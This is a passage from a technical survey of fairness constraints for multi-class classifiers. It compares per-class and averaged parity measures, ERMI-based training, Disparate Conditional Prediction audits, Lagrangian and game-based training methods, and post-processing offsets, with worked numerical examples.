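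| Sentence | Current rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Long | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

The medium rate cannot exceed 0.70 because the other two rates must each be at least 0.15. The three upper bounds add up to +0.90, although the three rates could not all rise at once under any causal model.

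The order of bounding and averaging now matters. With weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for short, medium and long sentences, averaging first and then finding the worst case gives 0.15, because raising the long rate by 0.30 means lowering each of the others by 0.15. Finding the worst case for each class and then averaging gives 0.30, which is too pessimistic because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. At a tolerance of 0.20, the classifier passes the first test and fails the second.

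Per-class constraints also reject this classifier at a tolerance of 0.20, since every class could change by 0.30. They are stricter than a bound on the average, but they don't combine incompatible worst cases, because limiting each class's worst case is the same as requiring every class to stay within the tolerance in every causal model considered. The conclusions about redundancy still hold because they apply within each model.

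Schröder and colleagues' formula uses two extreme distributions of the intermediate variable, one shifted as far as possible towards high values and the other towards low values, rather than finding each class's worst case separately. In the example, the rates of light, moderate and serious records would be 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60 in one distribution and 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 in the other. These distributions give the correct extremes for short sentences, long sentences and the weighted average. However, both put the rate of moderate records at 0.25, although it could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70. The formula would therefore give 0.15 as the largest change for medium sentences, which is half the true value.

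Each distribution adds up to one, so the bounds from this formula add up to zero over the classes, and bounding before or after averaging gives the same result. The formula misses some worst cases, but this does not affect the simulations, where the intermediate variable had only two values and the two distributions covered the whole range. When the intermediate variable has three or more values, a developer who wants a guarantee for every class could rank the records separately for each class, by how likely each record makes that class, and then calculate the extremes.

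## Single measures that keep every class in view

Unlike a signed average, an unsigned summary uses only the sizes of the per-class effects, so it is zero only if every effect is zero. Four common ones are:

- maximum: the largest |D(y)|
- mean absolute effect: (1/C) Σ |D(y)|
- total variation distance: ½ Σ |D(y)|
- sum of squares: Σ D(y)²

In the running example, where the effects are +0.10, −0.20 and +0.10, these measures come to 0.20, 0.133, 0.20 and 0.06. Renumbering the classes changes none of them.

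The total variation between two groups' class rates is the smallest share of one group whose predicted class would have to change for its rates to match the other group's. In the example, moving 10% of group B from short to medium sentences and another 10% from long to medium gives it the same rates as group A.

With three classes, the maximum and total variation are always equal, because the largest effect has to offset the other two. With four or more, they can differ. Suppose the court splits the medium band into two narrower bands, each with an effect of −0.10. No defendant's sentence changes and total variation stays at 0.20, but the maximum falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The mean absolute effect has a similar weakness, since adding three classes that nobody receives would halve it from 0.133 to 0.067.

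### How tolerances convert

At a tolerance of zero, all four measures impose the same requirement as per-class constraints. Above zero, they differ in how they let a model divide the permitted disparity among the classes.

Suppose every effect is within t of zero. Total variation equals the sum of the positive effects, and also the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. If k classes have positive effects, at most C − k have negative ones, so total variation is at most t times the smaller of k and C − k. That number is largest when the classes split evenly, which gives

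total variation ≤ t × (C/2, rounded down)

Suppose the developer limits the mean absolute effect to t instead. The absolute effects then add up to at most Ct. A single class can account for half of this total while the other classes share the offsetting half, so its effect can reach Ct/2.

With 28 classes and t = 0.02, both figures are 0.28. Under per-class constraints, 14 occupations could each be two percentage points more common in group B and the other 14 two points less common. Under the mean constraint, a single occupation could have a gap of 28 points. In either case, 28% of group B would have to change class to match group A.

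The table gives the worst cases with 28 classes when each measure is limited to 0.02. It uses the square root of the sum of squares, which is on the same scale as the effects.

| Measure limited to 0.02 | Largest possible gap in one class | Largest possible total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Root of the sum of squares | 0.02 | 0.05 |

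A developer using the mean to keep every class within 0.02 would have to limit the mean to about 0.0014. Limiting total variation to 0.02 also keeps every class within 0.02, but it is much stricter than per-class constraints because it restricts the total across classes too.

These conversions rely on the effects adding up to zero. Recall gaps need not add up to zero, so a single class can account for the entire gap that a limit on the average allows. A limit of 0.02 on the mean absolute recall gap over 28 classes would permit a gap of 0.56 in one class if the other 27 had none.

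### One number that still involves every class

Requiring the maximum disparity across classes to be at most t is the same as requiring every class's disparity to be at most t. Using the maximum gives the developer one number to report and one tolerance to set, but the optimiser still has to track every class.

Suppose four effects are +0.12, −0.10, +0.05 and −0.07. An optimiser that reduces the largest absolute effect starts with the first class. If it moves people from that class to the fourth until the first effect is +0.09, the second class then has the largest absolute effect. The optimiser must recalculate all four effects to identify this new target.

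A standard reformulation replaces the maximum of |D(y)| with a new variable c and requires D(y) ≤ c and −D(y) ≤ c for every class, which takes 56 inequalities for 28 classes. Total variation needs a separate variable for the size of each class's effect, and one more inequality to limit the sum of these variables.

### Dependence penalties

Exact statistical parity means that the predicted class is independent of the group. A developer can therefore measure how far the two are from independence and add this to the training loss as a penalty. One such measure is Shannon mutual information, which increases with how much a person's predicted class reveals about their group.

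Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use a related measure called exponential Rényi mutual information, or ERMI:

ERMI = Σ P(y, s)² / (P(y) P(s)) − 1

The sum in ERMI runs over every predicted class y and group s. ERMI is zero only if statistical parity holds exactly, and versions that condition on the true class are zero only if equalized odds holds exactly. The FERMI training method minimises the prediction loss plus λ times ERMI, where λ is a single weight that the developer chooses.

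With two groups, the formula simplifies to

ERMI = P(A) P(B) Σ D(y)² / P(y)

It is therefore a weighted sum of squared per-class effects. Dividing by P(y) makes gaps in rare classes count for more. A gap of 0.02 adds 25 times as much to the penalty when 2% of people receive the class as when 50% do. However, the factor P(A) P(B) makes gaps count for less when one group is small. This factor is 0.25 for groups of equal size but about 0.01 when one group makes up 1% of the population.

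In the running example with equal groups, ERMI is about 0.048 and Shannon mutual information is about 0.024, consistent with Lowy and colleagues' result that ERMI is an upper bound on mutual information. They also show that a small ERMI implies a small maximum violation. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), a successor designed to cope with changes in the data after training, uses this property in one of its proofs. But individual gaps can be much larger than ERMI, as the gap of 0.20 on medium sentences shows. For two groups of equal size, the largest gap can be as big as the square root of ERMI, so guaranteeing that every gap is within 0.02 requires an ERMI of at most 0.0004. If one group makes up 1% of the population, the same ERMI allows a gap of 0.10. A developer who trains with this penalty should still check the individual gaps.

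FERMI has one weight to tune, but its optimiser also keeps every class in view. Large models learn from small batches of data, and ERMI contains ratios that a small batch estimates with a bias. Lowy and colleagues avoid the ratios with an identity that, for a single term, is

a²/b = the maximum over w of (2wa − w²b)

For a fixed w, the right-hand side contains only averages over people, which a batch of any size can estimate without bias. The algorithm alternates between improving the model and improving the values of w. There is one w for each combination of group and class, so two groups and 28 classes require 56. Statistical parity also has 56 per-class constraints in this case when no class is left out.

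Lowy and colleagues tested FERMI on a data set of US communities classed as having high, medium or low crime. At the same maximum violation, FERMI had lower test error than the methods they compared it with, especially when they used many sensitive attributes. They used up to 18 binary attributes, which define 262,144 possible groups. The data set has only 1,994 communities, according to Boubekraoui and colleagues, so nearly all the groups are empty when all 18 attributes are used. The experiment also provides little evidence about problems with dozens of classes, since it had only three.

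Later work keeps the single penalty but changes its form or setting. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) combines ERMI with differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the method to f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Its conclusion leaves open which f-divergence gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

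### Disparate Conditional Prediction

A penalty such as ERMI is useful in training but hard to interpret in an audit. In *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers*, Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025) propose a measure of departure from equalized odds called Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP). It is the share of people for whom the classifier departs from a baseline common to all groups.

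Take the people in group s whose true class is j. The classifier's predictions for them can be written as a mixture:

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, s) = (1 − η) × baseline(k) + η × deviation(k)

The baseline is the same for every group, while η and the deviation can differ. For a given baseline, η is the largest proportional shortfall in any predicted class. If the baseline rate for a class is 40% and a group's rate is 30%, the shortfall is a quarter. DCP is the average of η over the population, using the baselines that make this average as small as possible.

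Suppose the rates in the running example are for defendants whose true class is medium, half of them from each group. The best baseline is group B's rates of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Group A's rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 equal the result of applying this baseline to three quarters of the group and giving everyone else in it a medium sentence. That remaining quarter of group A is 12.5% of these defendants, which is their DCP. Using group A's rates as the baseline would give 25%, because half of group B would have to deviate from it.

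With two classes, Sabato and colleagues can calculate DCP exactly, because the best baseline rate is always zero, one or the actual rate of one of the groups. With more classes, they know of no efficient exact method, so they calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they compare each predicted class with all the others combined, solve that two-class problem, and take the largest result for each true class. Any baseline gives a valid upper bound, so they search for one that gives a low upper bound by adding classes one at a time and then solving a series of linear approximations.

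The search matters because an obvious baseline can be very poor. For one three-class model, averaging the states' confusion matrices gave an upper bound of 59.64%, while the search found the exact value of 1.85%. If the model never makes a particular mistake in one state, any baseline that includes that mistake has a shortfall of 100% there, so everyone in that state with the relevant true class counts as treated differently.

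Sabato and colleagues audited 15 decision trees, each trained to predict a different attribute in US census data, using the state where people worked as the sensitive attribute. The lower bounds ranged from 0.86% to 8.29%. The lower and upper bounds were within 1% of each other for seven of the models, but for an eight-class model they were 8.29% and 23.61%.

They also audited models that predict the type of delivery, out of five, for about 3.8 million US births in 2017. The table gives the results for a decision tree. The last column gives an estimate of the lowest DCP consistent with each group's overall rates of true and predicted classes, which an outsider might know without access to the model.

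| Sensitive attribute | DCP from confusion matrices | Estimated best case from overall rates |
|---|---|---|
| Birth attendant | 1.91% to 2.08% | 0.75% |
| Father's race | 0.92% to 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Mother's race | 0.65% to 1.12% | 0.12% |
| Payer | 1.74% to 1.89% | 0.05% |

For the mother's race, the range is roughly 25,000 to 43,000 births. The best case can be far below the true value, as it is for the payer, so a low figure gives little reassurance. A high lower bound on the best case would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, even for someone without access to the model.

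DCP can never exceed the classifier's error rate, because a perfect classifier is always available as the baseline, and only misclassified people deviate from it. The eight-class model's error rate of 22.61% is therefore a tighter upper bound than the 23.61% that the search found. This is a limitation of DCP, because an accurate model always has a low DCP, however unevenly its errors fall. If a model misclassified everyone in a group that made up 1% of the population, and nobody else, its DCP would be at most 1%, although the gap in recall would be as large as possible.

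The same applies to rare outcomes. In *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, an earlier version of the work, Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) object that differences in probability are close to zero for rare classes, while ratios can grow without limit. They say their measure would be high if one group were twice as likely as another to have a rare disease wrongly diagnosed. This doesn't seem to follow, because if a model wrongly diagnosed 1% of healthy people in one group and 2% in another of the same size, DCP would be about 0.5%. DCP shows how many people a disparity affects, so an auditor also needs the per-class gaps to see how severe it is for a small group or a rare class.

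### Similar names for different formulas

Two papers can report a measure under the same name but calculate it differently. Sabato and colleagues note that some researchers who relax equalized odds use the sum of differences, while others use the maximum difference or ratios. Lowy and colleagues' "equal opportunity" requires the whole row of the confusion matrix to match across groups for each class the developer considers advantageous, whereas multi-class equal opportunity requires only recall to match. If every class counts as advantageous, their version is the same as equalized odds.

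A small difference in notation can also change what a maximum measures. Boubekraoui and colleagues define their "statistical parity difference" as

max over y of (P(Ŷ = y | privileged) − P(Ŷ = y | unprivileged))

The formula takes the maximum of the signed differences. In the running example, the result is 0.10 if group B is the privileged group, which is half the largest absolute effect. If group A is privileged, the signs reverse and the result is 0.20. Boubekraoui and colleagues say they consider absolute values of their metrics, but this helps only if they take the absolute value for each class before finding the maximum. Taking it afterwards changes nothing here, because effects that add up to zero never have a negative maximum. With 28 classes, the score could then be 0.02 even if one class had a gap of 0.54.

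The problem is worse for their recall metric, which has the same form. If the privileged group's recall is lower by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01 in three classes, the signed maximum is −0.01. Its absolute value is only 0.01, although the largest gap is 0.30.

Boubekraoui and colleagues' third metric averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates for each class, then takes the maximum. Suppose that, for every class, the model misses 20 percentage points more of one group's true members and wrongly assigns the class to 20 points more of its other members. The gaps cancel and the metric is zero, although the model is worse for that group in both respects. The training constraints don't have this weakness, because they limit every class in both directions. The metrics could therefore understate the disparity that remains in a model, even if the training method works as intended.

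## Training a model under many constraints

Most methods for training a model under constraints attach a multiplier to each constraint. Write cᵢ for the size of the i-th effect, τᵢ for its tolerance and λᵢ for its multiplier, which is never negative. The optimiser then works with a single total, called the Lagrangian:

prediction loss + λ₁(c₁ − τ₁) + … + λₙ(cₙ − τₙ)

With a multiplier of 2, an effect that exceeds its tolerance by 0.10 adds 0.20 to the total. Training alternates between adjusting the model to reduce the total and adjusting the multipliers. *Position* (2025) explains that a multiplier rises while the model violates its constraint and falls when the effect is below its tolerance. A fixed penalty, such as the λ in FERMI, is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant and the developer must tune it by hand.

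*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) calls this alternation a dominant method in constrained deep learning. It describes the overhead as negligible, since it consists only of storing and updating the multipliers. 84 multipliers add very little to a network with millions of parameters, but the optimiser also has to calculate 84 effects and find a model that keeps all of them within tolerance.

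### Training with causal constraints

Schröder and colleagues first train two auxiliary models, which estimate how the sensitive attribute depends on the observed common causes and how the intermediate variable depends on both. Their Algorithm 1, for averaged constraints, then repeats these steps:

1. Predict an outcome for each person.
2. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the mean outcome.
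3. For each effect, keep the bound with the larger absolute value.
4. Subtract the tolerance from each of these three values, weight the results by the multipliers and add them to the prediction loss.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the total.
6. After several rounds of steps 1 to 5, update the multipliers and increase the step size for the next update.

Training stops once all three worst-case effects are within tolerance and the prediction loss is below a chosen threshold, or when it reaches an iteration limit.

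In one of their simulations, a model trained without constraints had bounds of 0.06 and 0.14 for the direct effect, −0.25 and −0.14 for the indirect effect, and −0.02 and 0.01 for the spurious effect. Step 3 would keep 0.14, 0.25 and 0.02. With their tolerance of 0.02, the violations would be 0.12, 0.23 and zero. With their initial multipliers of 0.1, step 4 would add 0.035 to the loss.

Each multiplier should then rise by the step size times the violation. The step size starts at 0.02, so the multiplier for the indirect effect rises only from 0.1 to 0.1046. But the step size grows by half at every update, so after ten increases it is about 1.15, and the same violation would raise the multiplier by about 0.27.

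The update formula printed in both of their algorithms instead subtracts the step size times the whole effect. Because the effect is never negative, the multipliers could only fall, and the one for the largest violation would fall fastest. In the example, the multiplier for the indirect effect would fall to 0.095, while the one for the spurious effect, which is already within tolerance, would fall only to 0.0996. This is presumably a slip in notation, because the standard method subtracts the step size times the slack, τ − c. Their constrained model did end up with average bounds between −0.02 and 0.01 in this simulation. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should use the slack.

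### What grows with the number of classes

Algorithm 2, for per-class constraints, has the same loop but carries out steps 2 and 3 for every class.

| Quantity | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 2, C = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower bounds | 6 | 6C | 168 |
| Worst-case effects | 3 | 3C | 84 |
| Tolerances | 3 | 3C | 84 |
| Multipliers | 3 | 3C | 84 |
| Step sizes for the multipliers | 3 | 3C | 84 |

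The parts of training that take the most computation don't grow in this way. A network for 28 classes produces all 28 probabilities in one forward pass, whether or not the developer constrains them. Calculating the effects requires extra predictions, such as what the model would predict for a person in the other group, but each of these also covers every class. Because the Lagrangian is a single number, one backward pass is enough to work out how to adjust the model.

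All classes can also share the two extreme distributions of the intermediate variable that Schröder and colleagues use for their bounds. These distributions depend only on the data and the assumed strength of confounding, so the developer can calculate them once, before training. The developer could instead rank the records separately for each class to get a stronger guarantee, but the rankings depend on the model's predictions, so the developer would have to recalculate them as the model changes.

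Schröder and colleagues warn that many classes can be "highly challenging", but they don't explain this warning or test it in their experiments. They report no results for Algorithm 2 with more than two classes. A further experiment in the supplements, with continuous features, also has only two outcomes, and it uses a fixed multiplier of 2 and a loose tolerance of 0.5.

The extra arithmetic is small, so the difficulty probably has another cause. One possibility is the stopping rule, which requires every effect to be within tolerance at the same time. If each effect met its tolerance 95% of the time, independently of the others, three would do so together 86% of the time and 84 only about 1% of the time. Real effects are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but a single class with an effect outside tolerance is enough to keep training going.

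Noise is another possible cause. A batch of 128 people, the size used in the simulations, would contain about two people from each group for each of 28 equally common classes. If the developer calculates effects on batches this small, chance differences between people will look like unfairness. Step 3 takes absolute values, so these errors don't cancel out over time and could raise multipliers for constraints that the model satisfies.

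Gradient-based training also needs constraints that change smoothly with the model's parameters, so the constraints usually apply to predicted probabilities, not final labels. A model can therefore satisfy them and still label the groups very differently. Suppose everyone in group A has probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 for three classes, and everyone in group B has 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32. The groups' probabilities differ by at most 0.02 for any class, but the model assigns everyone in group A to class 1 and everyone in group B to class 2.

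### A game between a learner and an auditor

The exponentiated-gradient method, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* introduced for two classes, constrains the labels themselves. It works with any model that can learn from weighted examples. It treats training as a game between two players, which Boubekraoui and colleagues call the learner and the auditor. In each round, the auditor sets the multipliers to penalise violations, and the learner trains a new classifier to minimise the Lagrangian.

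The multipliers can add up to at most B, the auditor's budget. For each constraint, the auditor keeps a running score θᵢ, which starts at zero. After each round, the score changes by a learning rate times the amount by which the latest classifier exceeds the tolerance. The auditor then divides the budget like this:

λᵢ = B exp(θᵢ) / (1 + exp(θ₁) + … + exp(θₙ))

The exponentials shift the budget quickly towards constraints that the classifiers keep violating. The 1 in the denominator lets the auditor leave most of the budget unused when the classifiers satisfy every constraint.

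The learner treats the multipliers as adjustments to the loss for each decision. For the bank that approves 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, and the multipliers add 0.1 to the loss for approving someone in group A and subtract 0.1 in group B. If p is the probability that an applicant's true class is "approve", then in group A approval has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.1 and refusal has an expected loss of p. Approval therefore has the lower expected loss only if p is above 0.55. In group B, the threshold is 0.45. The multipliers change decisions only for borderline applicants.

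The final model is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each applicant, it picks one at random and uses that classifier's decision. The mixture can balance accuracy and fairness better than any single classifier in it, but two applicants with identical files can receive different decisions.

In the multi-class version, Boubekraoui and colleagues give each person a score for every class. The scores start at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, and the multipliers then adjust them. If the highest score is positive, its class becomes the person's temporary label. The largest absolute score becomes the person's weight. The learner then trains an ordinary classifier on the relabelled and reweighted data.

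One label and one weight capture all the relevant cost information when there are two classes, because only the difference between the two costs matters, but they lose information when there are three or more. Suppose a defendant's scores are 1.0 for a short sentence, 0.9 for a medium one and −2.0 for a long one. The temporary label is "short" with a weight of 2, so the learner treats medium and long as equally bad mistakes, although medium is nearly as good as short. The learner may therefore fail to find the best classifier for the current multipliers. The convergence theorem of Boubekraoui and colleagues accounts for such errors in a separate term, which extra rounds do not reduce.

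### How many rounds the game needs

The game is close to its solution when neither player could gain much by changing strategy. Boubekraoui and colleagues show that after T rounds with n constraints, the remaining gap is at most proportional to

B √(log(n + 1) / T)

plus the learner's own error. For a given target gap, the bound on the number of rounds is therefore proportional to B² log(n + 1).

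Under this convention, one constraint on a class rate takes four inequalities when there are two groups, so separate constraints on 28 classes take 112. With the same budget and target gap, going from 4 inequalities to 112 multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by log(113)/log(5), or about 2.9. Equalized odds with 28 classes takes 3,136 inequalities, 784 times as many as a single constraint, but multiplies the bound by only five.

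A simplified case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the classifiers keep exceeding one tolerance by 0.10 and meet all the others exactly. With the learning rate of 2 that Boubekraoui and colleagues used, the violated constraint's score θ rises by 0.2 per round. That constraint receives half the budget once exp(θ) equals n, or θ = ln(n), which takes 7 rounds with 4 constraints and 24 rounds with 112.

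The bound is useful for comparing problems but greatly overstates the work in a typical run. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* gives an explicit version. With a budget of 20 and a target gap of 0.05, it allows up to about 4 million rounds for 4 inequalities and 12 million for 112, and each round trains a classifier. Yet Boubekraoui and colleagues report average training times of about 10 seconds for statistical parity and for equalized odds, compared with about 2 seconds for ordinary logistic regression.

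Training with both criteria combined took only about 6 seconds, although this version has the most constraints. The number of constraints was evidently not the main influence on training time in these tests. However, the data sets had at most six classes, and the averages do not show how time varied with the number of classes.

With more classes, the computation required could grow by more than the factor of 2.9, mainly because of the budget, B. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* shows that the final mixture can exceed any tolerance by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, where ν is the target gap, before allowing for sampling error. With a budget of 20 and a gap of 0.05, this excess is 0.055. Reducing it to 0.02 requires a budget of 55, which multiplies the bound on rounds by about 7.6.

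The limit on the excess is the same however many constraints there are, but more constraints may have to share the budget. A budget of 20 is ample for one constraint that needs a multiplier of 2, but 28 such constraints need a total of 56, so the method will leave some of them violated. Raising the budget to 56 multiplies the bound by nearly 8, in addition to the factor of 2.9 for the longer list of constraints.

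Boubekraoui and colleagues set the budget to 1/δ, where the tolerance δ is usually 0.05. Tightening δ to 0.02 raises the budget from 20 to 50 and multiplies the bound by 6.25, a larger increase than going from one class to 28 causes. When they varied δ and the learning rate, the results were least stable on the two data sets with the most classes, though they describe the variation as contained.

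Each round also takes more computation. With 10,000 people and 28 classes, the learner needs 280,000 scores per round, and a logistic regression has a separate set of coefficients for each class.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* warns that its guarantees become vacuous when a developer combines contradictory definitions of fairness. Per-class limits on statistical parity do not strictly contradict each other, because a model that gives everyone the same class meets them all. But the paper guarantees only that the trained model will be nearly as accurate as the best model that satisfies every constraint, so if that model is inaccurate, the trained model will be too.

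A developer who wants a single classifier instead of a random mixture can try a grid of multiplier values and choose the best result. With two groups and two classes, statistical parity requires searching only one dimension. With four groups, it requires three dimensions, and equalized odds requires six, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* describes as computationally prohibitive. By the same reasoning, statistical parity with two groups and 28 classes requires 27 dimensions, so trying ten values in each would mean training 10²⁷ classifiers.

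### Predicting the multipliers with a model

When there are very many constraints, a developer can train a second model to predict the multipliers. In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) describe each constraint by its features and learn a function from those features to a multiplier. They developed the method for problems with many overlapping groups, uncertain group membership or a separate constraint for every search query. If queries arrive in a stream, an ordinary multiplier might be updated only once, so its constraint would barely influence training.

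The simplest multiplier model gives several constraints the same multiplier. With a shared multiplier λ, the constraint terms in the Lagrangian become

λ(c₁ − τ₁) + … + λ(cₙ − τₙ) = λ × (total effect − total tolerance)

The optimiser now uses only the total, so it enforces an average constraint. Narasimhan and colleagues regard this as a graceful failure, because a multiplier model too simple to enforce every constraint still enforces some average of them. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), which covers constraints that a function must satisfy at every point of its domain, also notes that multiplier models with too few parameters in effect enforce averages.

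Narasimhan and colleagues tested multiplier models of increasing complexity on the data set of US communities. The classifier predicted whether a community had a high crime rate. They defined 535 overlapping groups by racial composition and required each group's error rate to be at most 0.01 above the overall rate. The table gives the 95th percentile of the violations across groups, where a negative number means at least 95% of the constraints held.

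| Multiplier model | Violation, training data | Violation, test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| One shared multiplier | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| One hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Two hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Three hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The simpler multiplier models reduced violations on the training data but not on the test data. The two largest reduced violations on both but lost considerable accuracy, judged against the 0.30 error rate of predicting low crime everywhere. These two networks, with three inputs and two or three hidden layers of 50 units, have roughly 2,800 and 5,400 parameters, while an ordinary list would have 535 multipliers, one per constraint. The method therefore did not save memory here. It more likely helped by letting similar constraints share information,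 since an update for one group also adjusts the multipliers of similar groups.

Their ranking experiment compares averaged and separate constraints. For each search query, they wanted the ranking error rates of two groups of documents to differ by no more than 0.25. At the 90th percentile of test queries, the gap was 0.282 without constraints, 0.246 with a constraint on the average over queries, and 0.195 with a constraint on each query. Overall test error rose slightly, from 0.394 without constraints to 0.400 with the averaged constraint and 0.412 with separate ones. Separate constraints reduced the gap more than the averaged one, but many queries still exceeded the tolerance. Narasimhan and colleagues say the method's greatest weakness is that it cannot guarantee that every constraint will be met.

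They did not apply the method to constraints on classes, so we can only infer its value there. The features could include how common a class is, its position on an ordered scale, or a numerical representation of an occupation's title. For 84 constraints, an ordinary list of multipliers is simpler and can enforce each constraint separately. A multiplier model seems more useful for equalized odds with 28 classes and dozens of groups, which can require tens of thousands of constraints.

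A developer who shares multipliers between classes also has to write the constraints carefully. Take the running example, with effects of +0.10, −0.20 and +0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05. If the constraints limit the signed effects, sharing one multiplier gives

(0.10 − 0.05) + (−0.20 − 0.05) + (0.10 − 0.05) = −0.15

The total is negative, so the multiplier falls to zero even though every class violates its limit. Reversing the signs gives the same total. The total again reflects the uninformative equal-weight average. If the constraints limit absolute effects, as Schröder and colleagues' constraints do, the total is +0.25 and the multiplier rises. A shared multiplier then enforces a limit on the mean absolute effect.

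Narasimhan and colleagues also mention an earlier method that shortens the list without averaging. It divides the constraints into sets and attaches one multiplier to the largest violation in each set. For the causal effects, this would take three multipliers for any number of classes, one each for the worst direct, indirect and spurious effect. It would still limit the effects for every class. However, each multiplier would act on only one class at a time, and that class could keep changing.

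## Adjusting a trained model under many constraints

Post-processing changes only the step that turns a trained model's probabilities into a label. It suits models that are expensive or impossible for the developer to retrain. It also makes the difference between per-class and averaged constraints easy to see, because each constraint adds one adjustable number to the rule for choosing a label.

### An offset for each class

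Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, derive the most accurate classifier that satisfies statistical parity within a tolerance, for two groups and any number of classes. It shifts the probability of each class by an offset and then picks the class with the highest score. With D(y) as group B's rate minus group A's, the scores are:

group A: p(y) + β(y) / P(A)

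group B: p(y) − β(y) / P(B)

Here p(y) is the model's probability of class y for this person, P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of the population, and β(y) is the same number for both groups. If group B receives class y too often, β(y) is positive, which makes the class less likely in group B and more likely in group A.

The formula comes from weighing accuracy against parity for one person at a time. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Giving class y to one person in group B adds p(y)/2,000 to expected accuracy and 1/1,000 to D(y). If we subtract β(y) for each unit of D(y), the net gain is p(y)/2,000 − β(y)/1,000. Multiplying by 2,000 gives p(y) − 2β(y), which is the score for group B when P(B) is one half.

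Each β(y) is the difference between two multipliers, one for each direction of the gap, and Denis and colleagues show that at most one of them is positive. If the adjusted model's gap for class y is strictly within the tolerance, β(y) is zero and the class has no offset.

In the running example, with effects of +0.10, −0.20 and +0.10, only the medium band violates a tolerance of 0.10, and an offset for that band alone is enough to correct it. The offset moves people in group B into the medium band and people in group A out of it, until the band's effect shrinks to −0.10. The three effects sum to zero, so the other two must then add up to +0.10. Neither has grown, so both lie between 0 and 0.10.

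Suppose the groups are equally large and β(medium) is −0.02, so the offset for a medium sentence is +0.04 in group B and −0.04 in group A. A defendant has probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for short, medium and long sentences. In group B the scores become 0.36, 0.38 and 0.30, and the defendant receives a medium sentence. In group A they become 0.36, 0.30 and 0.30, and the defendant receives a short one. Two defendants with the same probabilities thus receive different sentences because of their race, which could count as disparate treatment.

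With two classes, only the difference between the two values of β matters, so one number sets both groups' thresholds. In the earlier bank example, with groups of equal size, a single β of 0.05 would produce the thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45.

### One multiplier for an averaged constraint

The same reasoning applies to other lists of constraints. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, consider any constraints that limit an average cost over people. They show that the best classifier gives each person a class that minimises

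expected error + λ₁ × cost₁ + … + λₙ × costₙ

with one multiplier for each constraint. The result requires that some classifier satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is always possible for parity constraints with a tolerance above zero.

An averaged constraint limits Σ w(y) D(y), so it has a single net multiplier μ, and the offsets become

β(y) = μ × w(y)

Under per-class constraints, the optimiser chooses the offset β(y) separately for every class, whereas under an averaged constraint it chooses only μ, and the weights fix the proportions between the offsets. With labels 0 (short), 1 (medium) and 2 (long), the offsets are 0, μ and 2μ, so the step from short to medium must equal the step from medium to long. Adding the same number to every offset does not change the predicted labels, so per-class constraints on 28 classes leave 27 free parameters, compared with one under an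 averaged constraint. If the weights are equal, all the offsets in a group are the same and μ has no effect.

In the running example, the effect on the mean label is already zero, so μ is zero and every sentence stays as it was.

The restriction also matters when the averaged constraint does detect a gap. In the earlier example, the model's rates for short, medium and long sentences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in group A and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in group B. To narrow the gap in the mean, the rule must lower group B's scores for long sentences twice as much as its scores for medium ones. If μ is 0.02 and the groups are equally large, the reductions are 0.08 and 0.04. A defendant in group B with probabilities of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30 then moves from a medium sentence to a short one, although the groups already received medium sentences equally often. Whether the medium rates stay equal depends on how many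 people happen to move from long to medium. Per-class constraints would let the optimiser set the medium offset to keep those rates equal.

### Finding the offsets with a linear program

Xian and Zhao find the offsets with the linear program whose size an earlier section described. Their method, LinearPost, handles any number of groups and all three fairness criteria. Its main unknowns are π(x, y), the probability that the adjusted classifier gives person x class y. For statistical parity, the program is:

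minimise the average over people of Σ (1 − p(y)) π(x, y)

subject to Σ π(x, y) = 1 for every person x

and |u(y, s) − q(y)| ≤ τ/2 for every class y and group s

The first line is the expected error rate. In the last line, u(y, s) is the rate at which group s receives class y, and q(y) is the central value between the groups' rates. The program is linear because each of these rates is an average of the unknowns.

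The solution gives predictions only for people in the sample, but the developer can use its dual values, one for each fairness constraint, to make predictions for new people. The size of a dual value shows how quickly the error rate would fall if the developer loosened that constraint slightly, and its sign shows which side of the limit is binding. Dividing each dual value by the group's share of the population gives the offset. For each class, the dual values sum to zero across the groups because the central value is free to move. With two groups, they are therefore equal and opposite, which reproduces the formula of Denis and colleagues.

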